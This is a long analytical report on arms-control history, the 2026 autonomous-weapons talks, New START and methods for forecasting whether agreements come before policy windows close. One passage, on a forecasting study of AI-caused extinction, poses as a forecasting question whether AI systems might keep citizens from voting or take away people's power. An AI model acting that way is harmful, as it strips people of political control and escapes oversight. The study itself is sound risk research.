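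In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps statistically analysed cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They compared pairs of countries year by year and found that attacks and serious plans were more likely when the two had recently fought, when their foreign policy interests diverged and when the country with the programme was highly autocratic. Because they included attacks that governments only considered, their study isn't limited to cases where governments chose force. But such plans are often secret, so the data probably miss some. Many of the actual attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the best-known exception.

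A successful raid may also lead a country to hide its programme. After the raid on the Osirak reactor, Iraq began a larger secret effort to enrich uranium, although scholars disagree about how close the reactor would have brought it to a bomb. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says that the June 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen. Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. According to The Insider, a Russian news site relaying an AP report, the IAEA does not know where the Isfahan plant is. The agency also cannot verify Iran's last known stock of 440.9 kg of 60% uranium, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The strikes reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium but made an agreement harder to verify.

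### The American debate over China, 1963–64

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used newly declassified documents to reconstruct how the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme but held back. In January 1963 Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told the director of the CIA that the programme and Cuba were the two issues foremost in the minds of the highest authority. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the Chinese facilities or sending covert paramilitary teams. American officials also discussed military action with senior officials from Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive (2001), where Burr and Richelson worked.

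In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Burr and Richelson believe Kennedy had joint action in mind, possibly military. The historian Lawrence Freedman thinks Kennedy had no specific plan and was not pressing for a strike. Either way, an attack would have been more dangerous without Soviet cooperation.

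State Department officials also questioned whether an attack was worth the risk. A department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not stop the United States from responding to aggression in Asia and that "present policies require no change". The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives the study much of the credit for American restraint. The study did influence senior officials, but the title overstates its role, since Lyndon Johnson's advisers also had to consider Soviet reactions and the consequences of starting a war.

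On 15 September 1964, Johnson's advisers provisionally ruled out a pre-emptive strike on China's nuclear facilities, without knowing how soon China would test a bomb. The National Security Archive recounts that Allen Whiting, a State Department analyst, took the construction of a test tower as a sign that a test was near and guessed 1 October, while CIA technical experts were doubtful. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but the debris showed enriched uranium, so a raid on suspected plutonium reactors might have missed the plant that made the fuel.

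China's bomb encouraged proliferation, although it did not lead to the war that some American officials feared. It strengthened support for a nuclear programme in India, which tested a device in 1974. Pakistan pursued its own bomb in response, and Khan, who built its centrifuge plant, later sold the technology to Iran and North Korea.

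## Agreements reached in time and deadlines that passed without closing a window

Historians keep studying the hydrogen bomb, multiple warheads and North Korea's plutonium because diplomacy failed to stop them. Cases chosen for that reason cannot show how often windows close before agreements are reached. Suppose governments face 100 policy windows. They agree in time in 40, have no acceptable terms in 40, and miss a real chance in 20. A historian who collects missed chances will find 20 cases, and in all of them the window will have closed before an agreement. The historian would find the same 20 cases if governments had agreed in time in 400 cases instead of 40.

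The list may also be too long. If the historian mistakes a quarter of the hopeless cases for real chances, the list grows to 30 entries, a third of them wrong. Successes are easy to overlook, because when a ban works the weapon never spreads and few people remember fearing it. But a list of successful treaties would make timely agreement look easier than it is, since governments readily ban weapons they do not much want.

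*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) reviews American attempts at nuclear cooperation with rival great powers and selects three with different outcomes. The Soviet Union took two weeks to reject Dwight Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal, under which each side could fly over the other's territory. A pause in nuclear testing lasted almost three years and then collapsed. A bargain over nuclear weapons in NATO succeeded. McDonnell concludes that cooperation is more likely when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, leaders take a long view, and cheating is hard to hide. Three cases are too few to give a success rate, but comparing the failures with the success can suggest why some agreements come in time.

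### The ban on blinding lasers

By the early 1990s engineers could build portable lasers that permanently blinded people, but no army had made them a regular weapon. Sweden had proposed a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) later held expert meetings on these lasers. The US Defense Department resisted a ban until September 1995. The next month, countries belonging to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser it had been preparing to produce. By May 2026 the protocol had 111 parties, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

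The ban required little of most armies. They could keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident, and they did not have to admit inspectors. Armies also had reason to fear that cheap blinding lasers would spread to their enemies. Nobody knows how many blinding lasers armies would have bought without the ban. The protocol is good evidence that governments can ban a weapon before it becomes entrenched, but weak evidence that they would ban one they considered essential.

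### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the early 1960s, Soviet leaders feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. The United States already kept some of its nuclear weapons in allied countries, where allied forces could use them with American permission if war came. It was also planning a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. The Soviet Union saw the fleet as a step towards a German bomb and would not accept a non-proliferation treaty that allowed the fleet.

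Lyndon Johnson gave up the fleet, and in late 1966 the Soviets stopped objecting to the existing arrangements. McDonnell found that the resulting draft of the first article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) hardly changed before the treaty was signed in July 1968. All three of McDonnell's conditions for cooperation favoured the bargain. The bargain left the military balance in Europe unchanged, and both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The fleet was also easier to give up because nobody had built it yet.

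The bargain needed supporters inside the American government too. Lawrence Weiler, a US negotiator, told Kimball and Atlas (*Lawrence Weiler*, 2017) that State Department officials responsible for Europe opposed it because it would antagonise allies. He doubted that the treaty would have succeeded then without the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Kennedy created in 1961 and which fought for it inside the government. He also recalled that an American and a Soviet delegate settled one problem over a picnic on Lake Geneva. Each told his own government that the other side had proposed the solution, and both governments approved it.

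The superpowers still had to win over countries without nuclear weapons. Weiler said their final concession to get the NPT was to limit its original term to 25 years. This fits Fearon's theory that governments settle sooner when an agreement will not bind them for long. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, by which time it had become the basis for many other agreements and institutions.

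The NPT came in time for West Germany, which joined in 1975, but too late for China, which already had the bomb. India refused to sign. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 25 or so that Kennedy feared, as Weiler remembered it. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American security guarantees and pressure also persuaded several allies not to build a bomb.

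### Two test bans, 33 years apart

When the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958, many American experts thought seismic instruments could detect violations. By January 1959, results from a recent American test series suggested that small underground explosions would be easier to hide than those experts had thought. The United States now wanted many inspections of suspicious tremors, which the Soviet Union resisted. At the Vienna summit in June 1961, Nikita Khrushchev insisted on no more than three inspections a year. McDonnell recounts that Kennedy came home looking for a way to leave the talks and have the Soviets take the blame. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, and the United States followed two weeks later.

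By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year, while the Soviets still offered three. If instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors a year and ten of them were secret tests, inspecting three tremors at random would have about a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and inspecting seven would have about a 53% chance. Inspectors could improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

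In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow avoided the dispute over underground tests by leaving them out of the treaty. They took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests from a distance. The ban came in time to reduce radioactive fallout, but it did not stop the superpowers from improving their weapons, and they carried out most of their tests underground after the ban.

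A treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature in September 1996. It has not entered into force because 44 named countries must ratify it first. Eight of them, including the United States, China and India, have not done so, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Yet from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear bomb. Better instruments had also weakened the old objection that countries could hide their tests. Monitoring stations detected North Korea's first explosion even though it was less than a twentieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

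The comprehensive test ban came far too late to prevent the hydrogen bomb, as Vannevar Bush's 1952 proposal might have done, or to limit the superpowers' arsenals to 1960s designs. But it could still make it harder for other countries to develop advanced weapons. The delay from 1963 to 1996 therefore closed the window for only some of the ban's purposes.

### Autonomous weapons and the 2026 deadline

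An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, from the UN's disarmament office, describes a meeting at which delegates recalled that appeal.

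The talks moved slowly, partly because delegates rarely met and every country had to agree. Review conferences are held every five years, and the previous one also stopped short of negotiations, according to Reuters' *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021). Countries later asked a group of experts to settle on elements of a possible agreement. The group had only 30 days of formal meetings from 2024 to 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In March 2026 its chairman, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that governments would realistically miss Guterres' deadline (Al-Monitor, 2026).

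The experts agreed on their elements in September. They said people must remain in command, that commanders should limit where, when and against what a weapon operates, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report significantly watered down. The ICRC pointed out that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the law of war and not agreed on what to prohibit. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict.

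In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on an agreement. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The vote could not bind the CCW, where a single objection can block a decision. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with proposals that were far apart, according to a summary by 日本時事新聞.

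| Plan | What experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Another proposal in the conference papers | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted plan | Agreement with its legal force undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

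The conference adopted its plan in the early hours of 21 November. The text says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will write an agreement over two years and recommend whether it should be binding. This goes further than their previous task, which was only to list elements, but any country can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

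Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, admitted that the result fell short of Guterres' goal. But she told reporters that the path to a binding agreement "is still open; it's not closed", according to the Turkish channel A News. The ICRC (2026) said the conference had missed an opportunity and regretted that it had not agreed to immediate negotiations.

They may both be right, because they were judging different things. The conference did miss its chance to start negotiations in 2026. But there is little sign that the United States or Russia would have accepted a binding mandate, so if their consent was necessary, governments did not miss a window in the strict sense. Guterres had chosen the end of 2026 as a deadline to put pressure on governments, and nothing happened then that would make a later treaty useless.

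Another group of countries could decide that it doesn't need the great powers. Erickson's *Changing History?* describes how campaigners for a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this after a CCW conference failed to agree on one in 1996. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW, without a consensus rule, and 122 countries signed a complete ban in December 1997, less than two years after the conference failed. Many countries that refused to join have largely followed the ban anyway.

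The landmine treaty is an encouraging example for campaigners, but armies may be less willing to give up autonomous weapons than mines. Retired military leaders helped the landmine campaign by arguing that mines had little strategic value, whereas governments are investing heavily in military AI. Support for a ban can also weaken after it takes effect. Several European countries have left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Without the United States, Russia and China, a treaty on autonomous weapons might still stigmatise their use, but it would not bind the countries best able to build them.

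Some of these weapons are already in service. Since the 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to search for enemy radars and dive into them. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that the drones had attacked on their own. Drones in Ukraine can steer themselves the last stretch to a target after jamming cuts the radio link. The experts' description excludes these drones when a person has already chosen the target and the time of attack.

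The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) says that countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. But A News cautions that public information does not always show how involved people were in a particular attack. Before the conference, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International argued in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that governments should act before such weapons "become entrenched in military practice".

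It is too late to keep autonomous weapons out of every arsenal, but there may still be time to ban those that target people, or to require commanders to limit the area and duration of an attack. Such rules govern how armies use a weapon, so they can still work after armies have bought it. But each army that comes to rely on these weapons will be harder to persuade, and the new plan gives the experts only 20 days of meetings before their report is due.

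### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty permitted one extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. When it expired, they could therefore not prolong it under its own terms, but they could still agree on new limits for the same weapons.

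In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump at first called this a good idea, but when the treaty expired he said he wanted a new and better one. Later in the month of the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Limits can survive this way without a treaty in force, as the SALT II limits did.

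Checking the limit is harder because much of the verification system was gone before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Without inspectors, neither country can count any warheads the other adds to its existing missiles. The two governments could still negotiate a replacement, but they would have to rebuild the inspection system and might have larger arsenals to limit.

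### Warnings that misjudged the danger

In the late 1970s Paul Nitze and other American hawks warned that Soviet multiple-warhead missiles would open a "window of vulnerability" for American silos by the early 1980s. They argued that an American president would then have to give in or attack Soviet cities, knowing the Soviets could destroy American cities in return. The warning was in effect a deadline for the United States to rearm.

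Soviet missiles did become a serious threat to the silos, but the United States also had bombers and submarines. The submarines at sea could destroy much of the Soviet Union, and Soviet planners could not expect to find them all. In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, found that the forces together were much less vulnerable than the silos alone. It recommended putting 100 new MX missiles in existing silos, and the United States eventually installed 50.

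The warning also damaged SALT II. Nitze used the threat to the silos to argue against the treaty, although it would have stopped the Soviets from putting more than ten warheads on their largest missiles. Without that limit, the Soviets could have made the silos even more vulnerable.

Climate deadlines are more disputed. In 2018 the UN's climate panel reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Campaigners and journalists turned this into a claim that the world had twelve years left. Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues objected, in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), that climate change has no such sharp threshold. They worried that people would stop believing scientists if the date passed without an obvious catastrophe, and that talk of an emergency could be used to justify risky measures such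 as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

Campaigners can reply that a particular temperature target has a closing date. The panel estimated that people could emit 420 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2018 and keep a two-in-three chance of staying within 1.5°C. At 42 billion tonnes a year, emissions would reach that limit in ten years. For an even chance, the limit was 580 billion tonnes, which would take almost fourteen years at the same rate. The date therefore depends on how much risk people will accept. Missing it would make 1.5°C much harder to achieve, but cutting emissions would still reduce further warming.

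### What a false deadline costs

A false deadline makes people less likely to believe the next warning. Suppose a government thinks an adviser is equally likely to be careful, with warnings that prove right 90% of the time, or alarmist, with warnings that prove right 20% of the time. It gives the first warning a 55% chance of being right. If that warning proves wrong, the chance that the adviser is careful falls to 11%, and the next warning has only a 28% chance of being right, so the government may ignore it even if the danger is real.

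People who believe a false deadline may also accept poor terms or even start a war because they think time is running out. If they believe the deadline has passed, they may give up on a policy that could still help. Publicising the deadline may not bring agreement closer, since negotiators often hold out until the last moment.

But a deadline that passes without visible harm was not necessarily wrong. The warning may have led governments to prevent the harm, or the harm may be real but slow to appear. A deadline is easier to judge if whoever sets it says which policy will stop working after that date and what will change. Guterres gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons, but that date does not mark the point at which any particular limit on the weapons stops being useful.

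## How to forecast whether closure or agreement comes first

To judge how urgently to negotiate, a government needs to know both when the window will close and how long an agreement will take. Five years is plenty of time for an agreement that takes one year, but not for one that takes ten. Usually nobody knows either, so a forecaster has to estimate how likely the agreement is to come first.

### A simple model of the race

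The simplest model assumes that closure and agreement each have a constant rate. If the closure rate c is 0.20 a year, the chance that an open window closes on any given day is about 0.20/365, or one in 1,825, however long it has been open. The average wait for closure is 1/c, or five years. The chance that the window is still open after t years is e^(−ct), where e is about 2.718.

Negotiators need time to work out the terms. Suppose the minimum negotiating time, d, is two years, and that agreement then arrives at a constant rate, a, of 0.25 a year, which means another four years on average.

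For the agreement to come first, the window must stay open through the minimum negotiating time. The chance of this is exp(−cd), which is about 67% here. From then on, either event can happen on any day, and the odds are a to c that the agreement happens first. That gives a chance of a/(a + c), or about 56%. Multiplying the two gives the formula:

P(agreement first) = exp(−cd) × a/(a + c)

With these values the answer is 37%. The inputs are hypothetical, but changing one at a time shows how much each affects the answer.

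| Inputs | Chance that agreement comes first |
|---|---|
| c = 0.20, a = 0.25, d = 2 years | 37% |
| Minimum time cut to 1 year | 45% |
| Agreement rate doubled to 0.50 | 48% |
| Closure rate halved to 0.10 | 58% |

Halving the closure rate helps most because it raises both parts of the formula. Faster bargaining can raise the chance that agreement comes first to only 67%, even if governments sign as soon as the minimum time is over. Comparing average dates can also mislead. When the minimum time is one year, closure and agreement both take five years on average, but agreement comes first only 45% of the time because only closure can happen in the first year.

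The time between signature and entry into force also matters. The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force ten months later, according to *Life after New START*. If an agreement in the example needs a year after signature to take effect, its chance of being in time falls from 37% to 30%.

The minimum time depends on what the parties are trying to agree. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) explains that a new treaty requires technical work on definitions, counting rules and verification, and calls a quick comprehensive successor to New START unrealistic. But the two governments exchanged notes to extend the existing treaty on 26 January 2021, only six days after Joe Biden became president. When time is short, a government may therefore do better to prolong old limits first. RUSI's *Beyond New START*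 suggested that the two countries could do this while they negotiated a replacement.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula assumes that the parties will eventually agree if the window stays open long enough, but sometimes no terms would satisfy every necessary party. If a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that acceptable terms exist, the 37% falls to 22%.

The forecaster should also become more pessimistic as talks drag on. An agreement has a 47% chance of still being unsigned after five years if acceptable terms exist, and is certain to be unsigned if they don't. Five years without a signature therefore lowers the chance that acceptable terms exist from 60% to 0.6 × 0.47/(0.6 × 0.47 + 0.4), or about 41%.

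The closure and agreement rates may also rise together. The Soviet atomic test of 1949, for example, prompted both the American hydrogen bomb programme and the proposal for a mutual pledge not to build the bomb. If a warning event at the start of talks doubles both rates, the window is less likely to stay open for the two-year minimum, and the chance of a timely agreement falls from 37% to 25%. Even if the event tripled the agreement rate while doubling the closure rate, the chance would be only 29%. If both rates double, the chance returns to 37% only if the minimum time also halves, which is another reason to have definitions and inspection methods ready before a crisis.

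Rates also change near a known deadline, since negotiators often hold out until the end. With a fixed closing date, the forecaster can add up the agreement rate over the remaining time to get a total, R, and the chance of agreement is 1 − exp(−R). Suppose the window closes in five years and the parties need the first two to prepare, so they can't agree before then. If the agreement rate is 0.10 per year for the following two years and 1.00 in the last year, R is 1.2 and the chance is 70%. But if the window closes a year earlier than everyone expected, R is only 0.2 and the chance is 18%.

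Forecasters are seldom sure of the rates. One who thinks the closure rate is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.30 should calculate the chance that agreement comes first at each rate, 58% and 25%, and average the two to get 42%. Putting the average rate of 0.20 into the formula would give 37%, which is too low.

### Choosing past cases

To estimate the rates, a forecaster can start with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to be a guide. The six Cold War talks compared earlier lasted about 39 years in total and produced five signed agreements, or about 0.13 a year. This rate is counted from the start of talks, so the forecaster doesn't need to add a minimum time. If only treaties that entered into force count, SALT II is excluded and the rate is 0.10.

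With only five agreements, the estimate of the agreement rate is very uncertain. A standard 95% range runs from about 0.04 to 0.30 a year. If the closure rate is 0.20 a year, the chance that agreement comes first could be from 17% to 60%.

Another possible reference class is attempts to preserve or restore existing nuclear limits. The extension of New START in 2021 succeeded, but efforts to keep North Korea's plutonium freeze in 2002, revive the Iran deal in 2021–22 and prolong New START's limits in 2026 failed. That is a success rate of 25%, with a 95% range from below 1% to 81%. Adding the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 raises the rate to 40%. The range accounts only for chance, and the real uncertainty is larger because well-known failures are easier to find than quiet successes.

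Forecasters can reduce this problem by deciding which cases to include before they check the outcomes, and by including proposals that never led to talks. They should match cases on features that affect speed, such as whether armies already have the weapon, whether the agreement needs inspectors and how many governments must consent. If two reasonable reference classes lead to different forecasts, reporting both is better than picking one.

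Closure rates are harder to estimate, because few people record when windows open and because many windows close gradually. A forecaster may learn more by asking engineers when the first test of a weapon is likely than by averaging old cases.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event if another happens. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What’s next for the Iran nuclear deal?* reports that experts thought the American presidential election was the biggest unknown about the deal's future. A forecaster might give a deal a 30% chance if one candidate wins and a 10% chance if the other does. If the candidates are equally likely to win, the overall chance is 20%, and the election result will raise or lower it by ten percentage points.

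It is often hard to know which events matter this much. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find them in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They used the question of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

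Each participant first estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that would change the estimate substantially. An event had to be at least 10% likely, though it could depend on an earlier event. Participants picked two to five of these events and estimated how much each would raise or lower the risk. Each event became a point on a branching diagram that led to the final outcome.

The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with exact conditions. For example, a general concern that AI might take away people's power became a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do one of several things, such as keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the risk of extinction would change if it happened or didn't.

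The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as the expected fall in uncertainty. If the current probability is p, they measure uncertainty by H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. If an event has probability q, and would change p to p₁ if it happened and to p₀ if it did not, the value of finding out is

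H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀)

Suppose an agreement has a 37% chance of coming before closure, and formal talks have an even chance of beginning within a year. If talks begin, the chance of a timely agreement rises to 60%, and if not, it falls to 14%. Measured as entropy, uncertainty is 0.95 bits now and will average 0.78 bits once the forecaster knows whether talks have begun, a reduction of 0.17 bits, or 18%. A surprise summit that settles the main dispute might raise the chance of a timely agreement to 90%, but if such a summit is only 2% likely, learning whether it happens removes only about 2% of the uncertainty on average.

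McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the 10 most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, removed only about 6% of the uncertainty.

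The comparison favoured the new method because the interviews were designed to find clues about extinction, whereas people may follow a popular question for its own sake. The superforecasters also spent no more than a minute on each forecast. More importantly, the scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do until the questions start to resolve. The method was also expensive, though the researchers think future versions could use fewer questions and shorter interviews.

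The Forecasting Research Institute has since opened part of the exercise to the public. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets people forecast the extinction risk with and without each of four indicator events.

Dai and colleagues tested whether AI models could find informative questions without interviews. They gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked each model for an event, due within a set 30-day window, that would change the odds. They compared the market price the day before the event was settled with the price the day after. The three best models, which newer ones have since overtaken, did only slightly better than a baseline using random moments, and the other five were statistically indistinguishable from it.

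### Writing a question that someone can resolve

Closure is a judgement about whether a policy would still work, so a forecasting question needs an observable event in its place. In early 1968, a question about the window for banning multiple warheads might have been: "Before 1 January 1970, will the United States or the Soviet Union flight-test a missile that releases warheads towards separate targets, according to either government?" This specifies the event, the countries, the date and the source, but it would also need a rule for disputed evidence, since American agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet SS-9 tests fitted this description.

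The event chosen to mark the window's closing has to match the policy's aim, since a weapon's first test may end the chance to prevent the weapon but not the chance to ban its use. If the event might not close the window, the forecaster should separately estimate the probability that it would.

Questions about agreements need equally careful wording. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States and Iran announce a new nuclear deal* (2025) counted an interim agreement with specific commitments but excluded a memorandum of understanding. The US–Iran memorandum of June 2026 was arguably both, since it included specific commitments and, according to AP, took immediate effect, so a question with the 2025 wording would have been hard to resolve. A clearer question would have been whether international inspectors would confirm by a given date that Iran had diluted its enriched uranium.

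The date of an agreement can be ambiguous. Metaculus treated the New START extension as settled on 27 January 2021, the day after the exchange of notes. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, closed its question on 3 February, when the Russian law approving the extension took effect. If the deadline had been 1 February, the two sites might have recorded opposite answers.

A question about which comes first should have three answers: agreement, closure, or neither by the deadline. With the model's original values and a five-year deadline, their chances are 28%, 55% and 17%. Without the third answer, nobody could resolve the question if the window was still open and the talks were still going on at the deadline.

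### Forecasts that nobody can score

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never comes true. In Metaculus' *Conditional on New START being renewed or replaced by another similar treaty*, 15 forecasters put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia by 2035 at 3.6%. In the matching question, *Conditional on New START not being renewed or replaced* (2021), 27 forecasters put it at 3%. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the treaty expired with no legally binding limits to replace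 it. The 3% forecast can therefore be scored, but the 3.6% forecast can't be unless a later treaty counts as a replacement. The title of the 3.6% question sets no deadline for a replacement, so it isn't clear when the condition has failed.

Policymakers usually want to know the difference between the two forecasts, but no outcome can test that difference for a single pair. Dai and colleagues have the same problem because they can see how the market reacted to what happened, but not how it would have reacted otherwise. They therefore average over many questions to judge the model that proposed the events, and they don't claim to measure the value of any single event.

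The difference between the forecast chance of war if a treaty is renewed and if it is not may not be the effect of the treaty. Governments are more likely to renew a treaty when relations are good, and good relations make war less likely with or without one.

### How forecasters have done

There are few public records of forecasts about arms agreements, and many of the final forecasts in them came too late to be useful. The final forecast for Good Judgment Open's *Will the New START treaty be extended by Russia and the U.S* (2021) was 100%, but it came a week after the two governments had exchanged notes. The site also gave a final 0% chance that the United States would rejoin the Iran deal before 2022, but that question closed on 1 January 2022, when the deadline had already passed.

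Earlier forecasts are a better test. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States return to compliance* (2020) stopped taking forecasts on the Iran deal seven months before its deadline. Metaculus' *Will the New START nuclear arms control agreement be extended or replaced* (2020) closed about ten weeks before the treaty was due to expire. Good Judgment Open's *Will formal negotiations between Russia and the United States on an extension* (2020) closed on the day it resolved, when its forecasters were still unsure. A copy of another Metaculus page, AlyssaStevens' *Will Russia withdraw from the New START arms control treaty* (2022), made in about October 2025, shows a fourth forecast, on renewing New START until at least February 2027.

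| Event | Forecasters | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START talks begin before October 2020 | 268 | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| New START extended or replaced by 5 February 2021 | 53 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| United States returns to the Iran deal by the end of 2021 | 257 | 56% | No | 0.31 |
| New START renewed until at least February 2027 | 71 | 45% | No | 0.20 |

The average score is 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% every time, so these forecasters gave little useful warning of which agreements would happen. Dai and colleagues found an average of 0.116 for Polymarket prices on their 293 questions. The gap does not show that arms agreements are twice as hard to predict, because four questions are very few and the table leaves out questions that ended near 0% or 100%.

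The Iran forecast closed on 1 June 2021, shortly before a more hardline president won Iran's election. The question's background notes had mentioned the election as a possible obstacle. Separate conditional forecasts for each kind of winner could have shown how much of the 56% depended on the result.

In March 2022, six months before the talks stalled, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group put the odds of reviving the Iran nuclear deal at even. He had stopped making predictions months earlier, according to GZERO Media's *Iran nuclear deal now a toss-up, says International Crisis Group expert* (2022).

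A forecast can also be accurate but miss the event that matters. The 255 forecasters who answered AlyssaStevens' question gave Russia a 1% chance of withdrawing from New START before 2023, and Russia did not withdraw. Less than two months after the question resolved, Russia suspended its participation, which did not count as withdrawal.

These questions covered at most a few years, while some policy windows may stay open for decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, examined predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. That is a reason to ask specialists when a weapon is likely to spread, but not evidence that they can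 predict treaties.

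## How to build a conditional pathway with go/no-go gates

The few public forecasts of arms agreements have done little better than guessing, so a government that plans around a single closing date may well choose the wrong one. A conditional pathway lets it prepare for several dates and includes go/no-go gates, where someone must check whether the plan's conditions hold. Flood engineers have developed this kind of planning in detail, because they must start work on defences decades before they know how fast the sea will rise.

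### From the goal to the gates

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out the best-known version of the method and tries it on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. Planners begin by stating the goal precisely enough to recognise failure. For the IJsselmeer, the goal was a century with no floods, no harm to nature, and water shortages no more frequent than the existing rate of about once in ten years. In arms control, "no flight tests of multiple-warhead missiles" would be precise enough because each side could tell when the other had broken the rule, while "a stable nuclear balance" would be too vague.

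Next, planners look for the threshold beyond which the current policy no longer meets the goal. The condition is usually easier to name than the date. An engineer can work out how high the sea must rise to top a wall, then use scenarios of fast and slow sea-level rise to estimate when it will. Haasnoot and colleagues call this date the policy's "sell-by date". A rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years away on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. They estimated that the existing Dutch water policy would last about 30 years and that improvements to it would add about ten.

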